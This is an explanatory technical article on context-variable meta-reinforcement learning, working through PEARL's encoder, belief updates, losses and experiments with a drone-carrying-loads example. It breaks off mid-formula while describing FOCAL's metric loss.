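# Context-variable meta-reinforcement learning: inferring or computing the context, and generalising to unseen environments

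## Tasks, environments and three kinds of policy

Context-variable meta-reinforcement learning trains one controller to work in many related environments. Besides its ordinary observations, the controller receives a short vector, the task variable z, that identifies its current environment. A neural network can infer z from the agent's recent experience, as in PEARL, the algorithm in Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues' *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019). Alternatively, someone can compute z from known facts, such as a weight read off a scale. A third kind of controller receives no z and treats every environment alike.

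### One drone, one load

The running example is a real quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained it to hook a container by its handle, carry it and set it down. The loaded containers weighed between 0.46 and 0.90 kg, and the drone had no measurement of the load. Hovering with the heaviest takes about 4.3 newtons more thrust than hovering with the lightest.

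When the container is fixed, the drone faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Here the state contains the positions, orientations and velocities of the drone and hook. The action is four numbers, the total thrust and the rates of rotation about three axes. The reward rises as the hook nears the handle and the load nears its target, and falls when the drone moves too abruptly, flies too fast or tilts too far. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

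A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the discounted sum of rewards, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Most algorithms get there by way of a value function: $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state s under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action a there first. The second obeys a recursion,

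$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\right], \quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

This recursion lets a learner reuse old data. A stored transition (s, a, r, s') supplies r and s' whichever policy chose a, and the current policy supplies a'. In off-policy learning, the learner can therefore fit Q to old transitions from a replay buffer, a large store of past experience, and use each one many times. On-policy methods learn only from what the current policy has just collected, and Rakelly and colleagues give this as the reason meta-learning methods before PEARL needed so much data.

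### Many loads

When the containers vary, c denotes the quantities that differ between them, such as mass, centre of mass and drag. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of MDPs with the same states and actions, in which c selects the dynamics $P^c(s' \mid s,a)$ and the reward $R^c(s,a)$. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) proposed the model in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* for cases like a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device. For the drone, only the dynamics vary, because a good delivery earns the same reward whatever the container weighs.

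In the model, c can change between episodes but not within one. Jin and colleagues also flew a box with a meal in it, 0.86 kg in all, whose contents could slide and shift the centre of mass in mid-air. The drone completed that delivery too, although the model doesn't strictly cover a load that can change during a flight.

Each value of c gives one task, and a probability distribution over c gives a distribution of tasks, $p(M)$. Meta-reinforcement learning trains on many tasks from this distribution so that the agent can adapt quickly to a new one. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop adapts to a single task from data gathered in that task, and the outer loop adjusts the inner one so that its adaptation gets better across tasks. The objective is

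$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{k=K}^{H-1} G_k \right],$$

where the agent gets H episodes in a task, $G_k$ is the return of episode k (counting from zero), and the first K episodes are free practice. With K = 2, the drone may fumble its first two flights with a new container at no cost, and scoring starts at the third. The choice of K changes what the agent learns to do. Free practice rewards risky exploration, while K = 0 makes every clumsy probe expensive.

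The problem is partially observed because the load is unknown. The full state consists of the current task's identity and the drone's physical state, but the sensors measure only the physical state. The agent therefore needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over tasks given everything seen so far. Together, the belief and the current physical state contain all the information in the history that is useful for making a good decision.

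### The three policies

The first kind of policy is a fixed-parameter baseline $\pi(a \mid s)$, which has no task variable and uses the same weights and settings in every environment. The usual way to make a good one is domain randomisation, which means training a single policy across many varied environments without telling it which one it is in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) justifies this by arguing that a wide enough range of simulated conditions will probably come close to the real ones. *RoVerFly* (2025) applies the method to a drone with a load on a cable, drawing the load's mass from 0 to 0.2 kg and the cable's length from 0 to 1 m at the start of each training episode. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), training with a randomised pendulum mass cut the activation rate of a back-up safety mechanism from about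 30 per cent to zero when the test mass was 0.7 times the normal one. The paper deliberately left the mass out of the policy's input, to match deployments in which nobody knows it.

The drawback of randomisation alone, according to *Towards Space-Based Environmentally-Adaptive Grasping* (2026), is that it treats differences between environments as random noise, which one policy "must implicitly average over". The averaging enters through the value function. If the replay buffer mixes flights with light and heavy loads, and Q has no input that distinguishes them, the fitted Q(s,a) settles on a mean over whichever loads tend to reach that state. A function Q(s,a,z) can keep the values for light and heavy loads separate.

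An inferred-context policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ gets the vector z from a second network, the encoder, which computes it from recent transitions in the current environment. The drone policy of Jin and colleagues is an example. A recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step, compresses the flight so far, and the policy acts on that summary and the latest observation. Any randomised policy with a memory also fits this label, since the memory can come to serve as z even if the designers didn't intend it to.

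A known-context policy has the same form, $\pi(a \mid s,z)$, but its z consists of, or is calculated from, known statistics, meaning quantities available without exploration. For example, z might be the measured weight of the box, or the mean and variance of past demand for a program that restocks a shop. Beck and colleagues treat learning with a known task as a separate and easier field, multi-task reinforcement learning, because the agent has nothing to find out. They add that the description must be informative, since a bare category label may give the policy no information about a category absent from training. A new weight of 0.7 kg can be related to training weights of 0.6 and 0.8 kg, but a new catalogue number can't be related to earlier ones in this way.

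| Policy | Form | Source of z | The drone meets a new container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-parameter baseline | $\pi(a \mid s)$ | none | It flies as it would with any other load |
| Inferred-context | $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ | encoder, from transitions in this environment | z starts out vague and sharpens during flight |
| Known-context | $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ | known statistics | z is right before take-off, if the scale is |

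The weights of all three policies can stay frozen at test time. Some meta-learning methods do keep training, such as MAML, which takes gradient steps on the policy's weights in each new task. In the two policies with a task variable, only the input z changes from one container to the next, so a drone adapts to a heavy box by running the same network with different numbers in a few of its inputs.

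### When z is worth having

Knowing the context c sometimes adds little. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee et al., 2026) calls a set of environments overlapping if a single policy that knows nothing of c can do well in all of them, and non-overlapping if every such policy without memory must lose substantial return in at least one. It classes ordinary variation in mass or gravity as overlapping. A drone that is sinking, for example, can add thrust without knowing why it sinks. The paper's standard non-overlapping case is actuator inversion, in which the same motor command has opposite effects in two environments, so no compromise between pushing left and pushing right works in both.

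Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) use a three-state example in *Contextualize Me* to show why a policy may need the context c. The same action from the same starting state leads to a state worth 10 in one environment and a state worth 1 in another, but a policy that sees only the state must behave identically in both. They prove that an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist for every such family of environments only if the policy also takes c as an input. They note that a policy without c can still be optimal in every environment if the observations happen to reveal which environment it is in.

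That happens more often than one might expect. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measured how much a hidden parameter $\theta$ adds to the prediction of the next state, beyond what the current state and action already supply:

$$I(\theta;\, s' \mid s,a).$$

In one of their simulations, a hidden force pulls a point mass toward one of four corners. If the state gave no clue and all four corners were equally likely, knowing the right one would improve the prediction by 1.006 nats (a nat is a unit of information, and identifying one of four equally likely options provides at most 1.386). At the states the mass reached under random actions, the gain was only about 0.11, because the pull had already affected position and velocity. Resetting both every ten steps raised the gain to 0.473, while resetting position alone raised it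 only to 0.143, so velocity seems to carry much of the evidence. They measured one-step prediction and trained no policies, so it remains unclear how much worse a controller would perform without knowing the corner. A load that drags a drone downward is the same sort of hidden force, so a test that only randomises the load may provide little evidence of whether a method can infer it.

### Two meanings of "context"

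The literature uses the word "context" and the symbol c for two different things. For Rakelly and colleagues, context means the history of transitions collected in the current task. For Hallak, Benjamins and in most work on contextual MDPs, it means the set of quantities that define the environment. "The policy conditions on the context" can therefore describe an inferred-context policy in one paper and a known-context policy in another.

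From here on, "context data" means the transitions (state, action, reward, next state) collected in the current environment. "Environment parameters" means the quantities that differ between environments, and c stands only for these. The vector given to the policy is called the "task variable" z, however it is obtained. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) also uses the name PEARL, but for an unrelated method that controls the energy use of buildings.

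### Testing in a new environment

Suppose training covered loads from 0.46 to 0.90 kg. A new box of 0.7 kg is in-distribution, so the policy has to interpolate. A box of 0.2 kg is out-of-distribution (OOD) and requires extrapolation, even though it is easier to lift. The distinction is less clear when the training range has gaps. Jeen trained simulated robots with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at 1.0 and 2.0 times. The test at 1.0 is interpolation, although training included nothing close to it. With two parameters, a policy may also face what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. If training varied the load only on a short cable, and the cable length only with a light load, then a medium load on a medium cable combines values that each appeared in training but never together.

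In simulation, Jin and colleagues' drone succeeded in 72.3 per cent of in-distribution trials, averaged over four kinds of payload, and in 49.4 per cent when the masses fell outside the training range. Results varied a great deal between training runs, with standard errors of 18.3 and 12.4 points respectively. Part of the drop may not be a failure to generalise, because changing a parameter can lower the best return that any controller could reach, as Benjamins and colleagues point out.

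The other distinction is whether the agent gets practice before it is scored. Zero-shot scoring starts with the first episode in a new environment (K = 0 in the objective above), and few-shot scoring starts after a few practice episodes (a small K). Kirk and colleagues allow a zero-shot policy to adapt within its one episode, so a drone that infers its load during the first seconds of a scored flight qualifies. Benad and colleagues instead describe zero-shot evaluation as evaluation without gradient updates. By that condition alone, PEARL would still qualify after several practice episodes, because its weights stay fixed while its context data grow. Two papers can thus both report "zero-shot" results when only one of the agents has had practice, and how well a known-context policy, which needs no practice, compares depends on which agent it is compared with.

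## How PEARL infers a task variable from experience

Rakelly and colleagues (2019) built PEARL ("probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL") from three neural networks. The encoder reads context data and outputs a probability distribution over the task variable z, the actor is the policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$, and the critic estimates the value function $Q(s,a,z)$. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call PEARL a landmark and a frequently used benchmark. According to *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), almost every later method that infers z from a fixed data set uses this three-network layout.

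### From transitions to a belief

The encoder handles one transition at a time. It takes $x_n = (s_n, a_n, r_n, s'_n)$ and outputs a mean $\mu_n$ and a variance $\sigma_n^2$ for each component of z. The mean and variance define a Gaussian factor, which expresses what this one transition suggests about the task. Multiplying the factors of all N transitions gives the belief about z:

$$q_\phi(z \mid x_{1:N}) \;\propto\; \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_n, \sigma_n^2),$$

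where $\phi$ denotes the encoder's weights. A product of Gaussians is itself a Gaussian, up to a constant. By the rule set out in *Product of Gaussian probability density functions*, the precisions (inverse variances) add up, and the new mean is the average of the old means weighted by precision:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

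Suppose z has a single component that came to track the drone's load during training, with higher values for heavier boxes. The first transition yields a factor with mean 1.0 and variance 0.5, and the second a factor with mean 0.6 and variance 0.25. Their precisions are 2 and 4, which sum to 6, so the belief has variance 1/6. Its mean is (2 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.6)/6 = 0.733, which is closer to 0.6 than to 1.0 because the second factor is twice as precise. A third transition would add one term to each sum, so the agent can store two running totals per component instead of the whole history.

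The formula for the variance does not include the means. If the second factor had a mean of −3.0 instead of 0.6, the two transitions would strongly conflict, but the variance would still be 0.167, and the combined mean would be −1.667. Each added transition therefore narrows the belief, whether or not it is consistent with the others. With N equally precise factors, the variance is 1/N of a single factor's.

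The order of the transitions makes no difference to either sum. Rakelly and colleagues chose this property on purpose, and the reason lies in the Markov assumption. For the drone, whose reward works the same way under every load, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the environment parameters c as

$$p(c \mid x_{1:N}) \;\propto\; p(c) \prod_{n=1}^{N} P^c(s'_n \mid s_n, a_n).$$

The policy's action probabilities cancel because the policy does not take c as input, so it would have chosen the same actions with the same probability under any load. This leaves one term per transition, and the order of the terms doesn't matter. An unordered collection of transitions therefore contains all the evidence about the task.

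The argument fails if the sensors miss part of the physical state. In Jin and colleagues' test with the sliding meal, the previous second of flight contains information about where the food is now, and shuffling the transitions destroys that information. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says PEARL's main drawback is that it ignores temporal structure.

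Users also have to decide which parts of a transition the encoder receives. By default, garage, an open-source library whose PEARL code derives from the original implementation, passes on only the state, action and reward, not the next state. That is enough when tasks differ in their rewards. To train the drone, users would have to include the next state, because the load affects only how the drone moves.

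### The missing prior

The formula for $p(c \mid x_{1:N})$ includes the prior $p(c)$, the probability of each load before any flight, but PEARL's product of factors has no such term. PEARL's prior is a unit Gaussian $p(z) = \mathcal{N}(0, I)$, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every component, and the agent samples from it only while it has no data. The garage code resets the belief to this prior at the start of a task, and once context data arrive, it computes the new belief from their factors alone.

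In the worked example, including the prior as a third factor would change the mean from 0.733 to 0.629 and the variance from 0.167 to 0.143. The difference matters more when evidence is weak. After a single transition whose factor has mean 1.0 and variance 4, PEARL's belief also has variance 4, so it is wider than the prior. Including the prior would reduce the variance to 0.8.

In principle the encoder could learn to make up for the omission, by building a share of the prior into every factor. You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, worked out what that would require. By Bayes' rule the exact posterior is proportional to $p(z)\prod_n p(z \mid x_n)/p(z)$. Spreading the leftover powers of the prior evenly over N factors gives each one the target

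$$p(z)^{\frac{1}{N}-1}\; p(z \mid x_n).$$

The target for each factor depends on N, the number of transitions. If a transition by itself would justify a belief with precision 1.5 under the unit-Gaussian prior, its factor should have precision 1.5 when it is the only transition, 1.0 when there are two, and 0.51 when there are a hundred. The encoder can't produce all three values because its input is a single transition, without the count.

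Training on context sets of a fixed size hides much of this problem. Liu's *Probablistic Embeddings for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* lists garage's default settings as 100 transitions per context set and episodes of up to 200 steps. Two full practice episodes in a new task would supply 400 transitions, and a belief built from 400 similar factors has about a quarter of the variance the policy was trained with.

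It is harder to say how much the missing prior lowers PEARL's return. You and Kurniawati's method, GLiBRL, computes an exact Bayesian update and reached up to 1.8 times PEARL's return on simulated running tasks, with the same underlying learning algorithm and the same million training steps. But GLiBRL also learns by predicting transitions and rewards, and it updates its belief during an episode. You and Kurniawati scored agents from the first episode, which favours an agent that updates within the episode over one that begins by acting on a random z, so the gap can't be attributed to the missing prior alone.

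### The actor and the critic

PEARL trains its policy with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its action choices are. It stops the policy from settling on one action too early. The only change PEARL makes is to feed z to both networks alongside the state, as if it were a few extra sensor readings. The critic's loss is

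$$L_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(Q(s,a,z) - \big(r + \gamma \bar V(s', \bar z)\big)\Big)^2\right], \qquad z \sim q_\phi(z \mid x_{1:N}).$$

This is the Bellman error, which turns the recursion for Q from the previous section into a quantity to minimise. The published formula leaves out the discount factor $\gamma$, but garage's code includes it, at 0.99. The estimate $\bar V$ comes from a target network, a copy of the value network that is updated slowly so that the critic's target doesn't jump with every update. In garage, the copy moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the original at each step. The bar over z means that no gradient flows back through z.

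The actor's loss is

$$L_{\text{actor}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s,\bar z)\,\Big\|\, \frac{\exp Q(s,\cdot,\bar z)}{\mathcal{Z}(s)}\right)\right],$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution lies from another and equals zero when they coincide. The term $\mathcal{Z}(s)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Up to a constant, the loss is the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s,\bar z) - Q(s,a,\bar z)$ over the policy's own actions. It falls when the policy prefers actions the critic rates highly, and it rises when the policy becomes too sure of itself. Here too z carries a bar, so the actor's loss never changes the encoder.

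### The encoder's objective and its sign

The encoder minimises the critic's loss plus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi(z \mid x_{1:N})}\big[L_{\text{critic}}\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x_{1:N})\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

The published version is confusing about the sign of the KL term. It writes $R(\mathcal{T},z)$ in place of the critic's loss used here, allows R to be any of several objectives, and calls the whole expression a variational lower bound. A lower bound is maximised, and maximising this expression with a plus sign before the KL term would push the belief as far from the unit Gaussian as possible. The workshop version defines R as the Bellman error, so both terms are losses to minimise and the plus sign is correct. The pseudocode is consistent with this, since it updates the encoder's weights by gradient descent on the sum.

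For a belief with one component, the penalty has a simple form:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

The belief from the worked example, with mean 0.733 and variance 0.167, has a KL divergence of 0.75 nats from the standard normal prior. With garage's default weight $\beta = 0.1$, this adds 0.075 to the loss.

The KL term acts as an information bottleneck. Averaged over context sets, it is at least as large as the mutual information between z and the context data, so penalising it limits how much information the encoder passes to the policy. Training favours encoding information only when it reduces the critic's error by more than it increases the penalty. Rakelly and colleagues intended this to limit overfitting by keeping out details of the training tasks that don't help with control.

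The KL penalty also matters at test time, most of all in the first episode of a new task. During the gradient steps, the actor and critic receive only values of z drawn from beliefs based on data, but the first z in a new task comes from the unit Gaussian. Only the KL penalty keeps these two sets of values close, so without it the policy could run the first episode on a z unlike any it was trained on.

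### Learning from the critic's error

z has no predefined meaning, and the encoder learns what it should represent from the gradient of the critic's loss. Suppose the drone applies a particular thrust in a particular state, and the correct value is 8 with a light box and 2 with a heavy one. If z is the same for both boxes, the critic's best prediction is 5, which gives a squared error of 9 in each case. If z differs, the critic can predict 8 and 2 with no error. Changing the encoder's weights so that its beliefs about z differ between the two boxes therefore lets the critic reduce its loss.

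PEARL uses the reparameterisation trick to pass the gradient back through a random draw. It writes the sample as $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a unit Gaussian. Because the randomness is all in $\varepsilon$, the loss has ordinary derivatives with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The gradient then passes through the precision-weighted sums to each transition's factor.

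As a result, z records differences in value, and other differences only by accident. If two boxes of different shape need the same thrust and earn the same return in every state, training through the critic does not push the encoder to separate them, and the penalty discourages it from doing so. Rakelly and colleagues also tried training the encoder to raise the actor's returns or to reconstruct states and rewards, and report that training it through the critic worked better than either.

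The encoder also learns from the critic's errors, which is a weakness of this design. The critic's target includes its own estimate of the next state's value, and that estimate is mostly wrong early in training. According to *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, this is why FOCAL, a later algorithm for learning from fixed data sets, stopped the critic's gradient from reaching the encoder. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) still uses the original design. It trains a PEARL-style encoder through two critics at once, one for reward and one for safety constraints, and still pulls the task variable towards a unit Gaussian.

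### Recent data for the encoder, all data for the rest

Drawing all the data for meta-learning from a replay buffer works badly because it creates a mismatch between training and testing. In a new task, the encoder receives transitions that the current policy has just produced, whereas the buffer also holds transitions from every earlier version of the policy, including the unskilled first ones. A drone's encoder trained on that mixture might learn to recognise a heavy box by the way the drone hits the floor, which would never happen under a competent policy.

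Unlike the encoder, the critic can learn from data collected by any policy, because its recursion holds whichever policy chose the action. PEARL therefore trains the actor and critic on samples from the whole buffer, but draws the encoder's context from the most recently collected batch, which the agent replaces every 1,000 optimisation steps. This context is slightly stale by the end of each cycle, but Rakelly and colleagues found that it performed as well as strictly on-policy context and needed less data.

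Off-policy training reuses each transition many times. Under the defaults Liu lists, the agent collects 1,000 transitions in each of 5 tasks, then takes 2,000 gradient steps, each using 256 transitions from each of 16 tasks. That is about 8.2 million draws from the buffer, or about 1,600 for each new transition.

### Training and testing, step by step

Meta-training alternates between collecting data and updating the networks:

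1. For each of a set of training tasks, the agent empties its context, draws z from the unit Gaussian and acts on it, storing the transitions in that task's buffer.
2. It computes a belief from the new transitions, draws another z and collects more data, for several rounds.
3. For each task in a training batch, it draws a context set from recent data and a separate batch of transitions from the whole buffer.
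4. It encodes the context, draws one z, and computes the losses of the actor and critic on the separate batch with that z as input.
5. It sums the losses over tasks and updates all three networks, the encoder by the critic's loss and the KL penalty. After many such updates it returns to step 1.

The garage code refines the first two steps. With Liu's settings, the agent gathers 400 transitions per task while acting on samples from the unit Gaussian, then another 600 while acting on its updated belief. Only the first 400 go into the encoder's buffer, so the encoder trains on data like that from the first episode in a new task, when the agent knows nothing about the task.

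At test time the agent draws z from the unit Gaussian and keeps it for one whole episode. It then adds the episode's transitions to the context, computes the belief, and draws a new z from it for the next episode. Nothing else changes between episodes. With Liu's settings z has five components, so the agent represents everything it has learned about the task with five means and five variances.

### Trying out one task at a time

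Posterior sampling, which predates deep learning, means acting on a single draw from the belief for a whole episode. Classically, the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible MDPs, samples one, acts optimally for it until the episode ends, and then updates the distribution. PEARL replaces the explicit MDPs with values of z. Because z is trained to encode a value function, each draw is a guess about which actions lead to high return.

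Keeping the guess for a whole episode makes exploration purposeful. A point robot searching for a hidden goal mostly undoes its own progress if it adds fresh random noise to its movement at each step. Twenty unit steps in random directions leave it about 4.5 units from the start, whereas a robot that draws one goal and heads for it travels 20 units in twenty steps. Even if it finds no reward there, the trip provides evidence about that location, and the robot draws its next guess from a belief updated with that evidence.

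However, PEARL can explore inefficiently. A drone under PEARL would make its first flight with thrust suited to a randomly sampled load, and it would not revise that guess until it landed. The losses also don't reward an informative first episode, since the actor learns only to act well for the z it has. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gives a small gridworld example in which posterior sampling needed six episodes to match the best possible return, while an ideal searcher matched it from the second.

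The Gaussian form also limits which beliefs PEARL can represent. Once the robot has tried the middle of a row of possible goals and found nothing, its belief should have two peaks, one on either side of the middle. A single Gaussian can't represent this belief because it has only one peak.

### The 2019 experiments

Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on six families of tasks for legged robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The table lists the number of tasks in each family and the length of PEARL's learning curves in the workshop version. According to the conference paper, the curves were cut off where PEARL converged.

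| Family | What differs between tasks | Training / test tasks | PEARL's training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah-Fwd-Back | running direction (reward) | 2 in all | 5 million |
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | target speed (reward) | 100 / 30 | 2 million |
| Humanoid-Direc-2D | running direction on a plane (reward) | 100 / 30 | 1 million |
| Ant-Fwd-Back | running direction (reward) | 2 in all | 3 million |
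| Ant-Goal-2D | goal position (reward) | 100 / 30 | 10 million |
| Walker-2D-Params | physical parameters (dynamics) | 40 / 10 | 5 million |

Every episode lasted 200 steps. In each test task, an agent ran two practice episodes, and its score was its average return in the episodes that followed, so these are few-shot results. The experiments compared PEARL with three on-policy methods, each trained for 100 million steps. ProMP and MAML-TRPO adapt by taking gradient steps on the policy, and RL² relies on the memory of a recurrent network. The results are averages over three random seeds.

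PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than these methods, and its final return was 50 to 100 per cent higher in five of the six families. This was a large improvement at the time. The results come from only three seeds, which is few for reinforcement learning because runs can vary a lot, but a factor of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear which part of PEARL produced its advantage over the other methods. Those methods were all on-policy, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of inferring a task variable from the effect of reusing old data. The natural control would be an off-policy agent with a plain recurrent memory. Rakelly and colleagues tried to adapt one, recurrent DDPG, but couldn't get reasonable results from it. They suspected that the causes were the mismatch between old and fresh data and the difficulty of training on whole trajectories.

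Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues warned in the notes to PEARL's public code on 22 May 2020 that the code did not reproduce the Ant-Goal-2D experiment correctly. The same notes list a fix for the recurrent version of the encoder, described as "currently incorrect", as outstanding work. It is unclear from the notes whether either fault affected the published curves.

### The hidden goal

The locomotion tasks give a reward at every step, so even a poor first episode provides plenty of information about the task. To test exploration, Rakelly and colleagues used a point robot on a plane with a goal on the edge of a semi-circle. The robot receives a reward only within 0.2 of the goal in one version and 0.8 in the other. They drew 100 goals for training and another 100 for testing.

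PEARL began to adapt after five episodes on average. It reached a higher final return than MAESN, an earlier method that also has a probabilistic task variable but adjusts it by gradient descent in each new task. PEARL trained on about 1 million steps and MAESN on about 100 million.

However, the robot received a dense reward during training, one that gave feedback everywhere and not just near the goal. Rakelly and colleagues adopted this from the MAESN work, because training on sparse rewards would have meant solving many hard search problems from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can search efficiently for a hidden goal once it has learned from dense rewards where goals tend to be. A designer who can't supply a dense reward in training would need another way to start the agent learning.

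### What happened when parts were removed

Three sets of ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time, tested the main design choices.

In the first experiment, on Half-Cheetah-Vel, a recurrent network that read whole trajectories in order replaced the product of factors. When the actor and critic still trained on shuffled transitions, the return was about the same as PEARL's, though optimisation was slower. When they trained on whole trajectories too, performance fell steeply. The recurrent encoder by itself therefore did little harm, and the damage came from feeding correlated data to the actor and critic. This is a narrower conclusion than that of You and Kurniawati, who cite the experiment as evidence that order-sensitive encoders combine badly with soft actor-critic. On this evidence, the main benefit of the product of factors is faster optimisation.

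The second set varied the source of the context. Drawing it from the entire buffer instead of from recent data significantly reduced performance. Using the same old batch for the context and for the actor and critic did better than drawing two separate old batches. Rakelly and colleagues suggest that the correlation between the context and the training data may make learning easier. These results are the most direct evidence that an encoder performs worse when the data it reads come from a different policy than the data it learned on, even though the tasks are the same.

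The last ablation replaced the distribution over z with a single point on the hidden-goal problem, and the deterministic agent failed to solve it. In garage's version of this variant, z is the plain average of the encoder's outputs and starts at zero, so every attempt begins from the same guess before any reward arrives. The only randomness left is in the individual actions, which is an inefficient way to explore. The experiment covered only the sparse task, so it doesn't show whether a probabilistic z helps when rewards are frequent. Making z deterministic also removes the information bottleneck, because a point has no finite KL divergence from a Gaussian, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

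### Test tasks from the training distribution

PEARL's problem statement assumes that test tasks come from the same distribution $p(M)$ as the training tasks, and the experiments follow this assumption. The two forward-and-back families have only two tasks each, so the agent has already trained on both and at test time only has to infer which one it is in.

In the larger families, the test tasks were new but lay among the training tasks. If the 100 training speeds for the half-cheetah are drawn uniformly from a range, neighbouring speeds are on average about 1 per cent of the range apart. A test speed drawn from the same range nearly always falls between two nearby training speeds, so the encoder and policy have to interpolate over only a very short distance.

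Only Walker-2D-Params varies the dynamics, as a drone's load does, and it has the fewest tasks of the four larger families, with 40 for training and 10 for testing. Like the others, it draws both sets from one distribution. The 2019 paper has no test outside the training range, like the one with the drone's 0.2 kg box. The first hint of how PEARL handles less familiar tasks came from the robot-arm benchmark Meta-World, whose ML10 test holds out five manipulation tasks that differ from the ten in training. PEARL's success rate on ML10 was below 3 per cent after 100 million steps, which is why You and Kurniawati say they left it out of their own ML10 comparison.

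## Other ways to train the encoder and to use its output

PEARL trains its encoder through the critic's error, so z separates two environments only when the same action has a different value in each. Other methods also use a policy that acts on an encoder's output, but they train the encoder with a different loss. This changes what z represents, because the encoder learns to pick out whichever differences between environments lower that loss.

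### Predicting rewards and next states

VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, trains the encoder to make prediction possible. At every step t, a recurrent network reads the trajectory so far, $\tau_{:t}$, and outputs a mean and a variance for each component of z. A decoder then takes a sample of z and predicts the rewards and next states of the whole trajectory, including the steps after t, which are on record by the time training takes place. Encoder and decoder together maximise an evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that never exceeds the log probability of the data:

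$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau_{:t})}\Big[\sum_i \log p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i,a_i,z) + \log p(r_{i+1} \mid s_i,a_i,s_{i+1},z)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(z \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

Predicting the future requires z to hold what the past implies about situations the agent hasn't met, whereas a decoder that predicted only the past would let z just store what had happened. For example, one second of hovering has to support a prediction of how the drone will respond in a sharp turn, which is possible because the load affects both.

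The KL term measures how far each belief is from the previous step's belief, and only the first belief is compared with the unit Gaussian. If one more step moves the belief from mean 0.6 and variance 0.20 to mean 0.7 and variance 0.18, the penalty is 0.03 nats. PEARL always compares with the unit Gaussian, so its penalty for the new belief would be 0.69 nats, applied again at every update.

Zintgraf and colleagues usually trained the encoder without the policy's gradient. They found the gradient unnecessary, and training ran considerably faster without it. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which also uses VariBAD's encoder, blocks the gradient too.

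With reconstruction, z records whatever helps prediction, even if it doesn't matter for control. Two boxes that sway slightly differently get different values of z even if the best thrust is the same for both. Reconstruction is also computationally demanding when states are images. *ContraBAR* (2023), a contrastive alternative to VariBAD, points out that VariBAD's reward decoder takes both $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ as input, so training must keep the computations for a whole image sequence in memory, about 120 steps on average in these domains.

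A simpler signal drops the rewards. In the method that Benad and colleagues call dynamic model alignment, the encoder turns a sliding window of recent transitions into z, and a second network uses z to predict the change in state $\delta s = s' - s$. Both minimise

$$\|\widehat{\delta s} - \delta s\|^2.$$

Here z describes only the dynamics. This suits a drone with an unknown load. But two simulated cheetahs with different target speeds obey the same physics, so this loss can't separate them.

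### Telling tasks apart

Metric losses skip prediction and act on z directly. FOCAL, the algorithm for fixed data sets that shields its encoder from the critic, compares encodings in pairs:

$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} \|z_i - z_j\|^2 & \text{if both come from the same task} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\lambda}{\|z_i - z_j\|^{n} + \epsilon} & \text{if they come from different tasks,}\end{cases}$$

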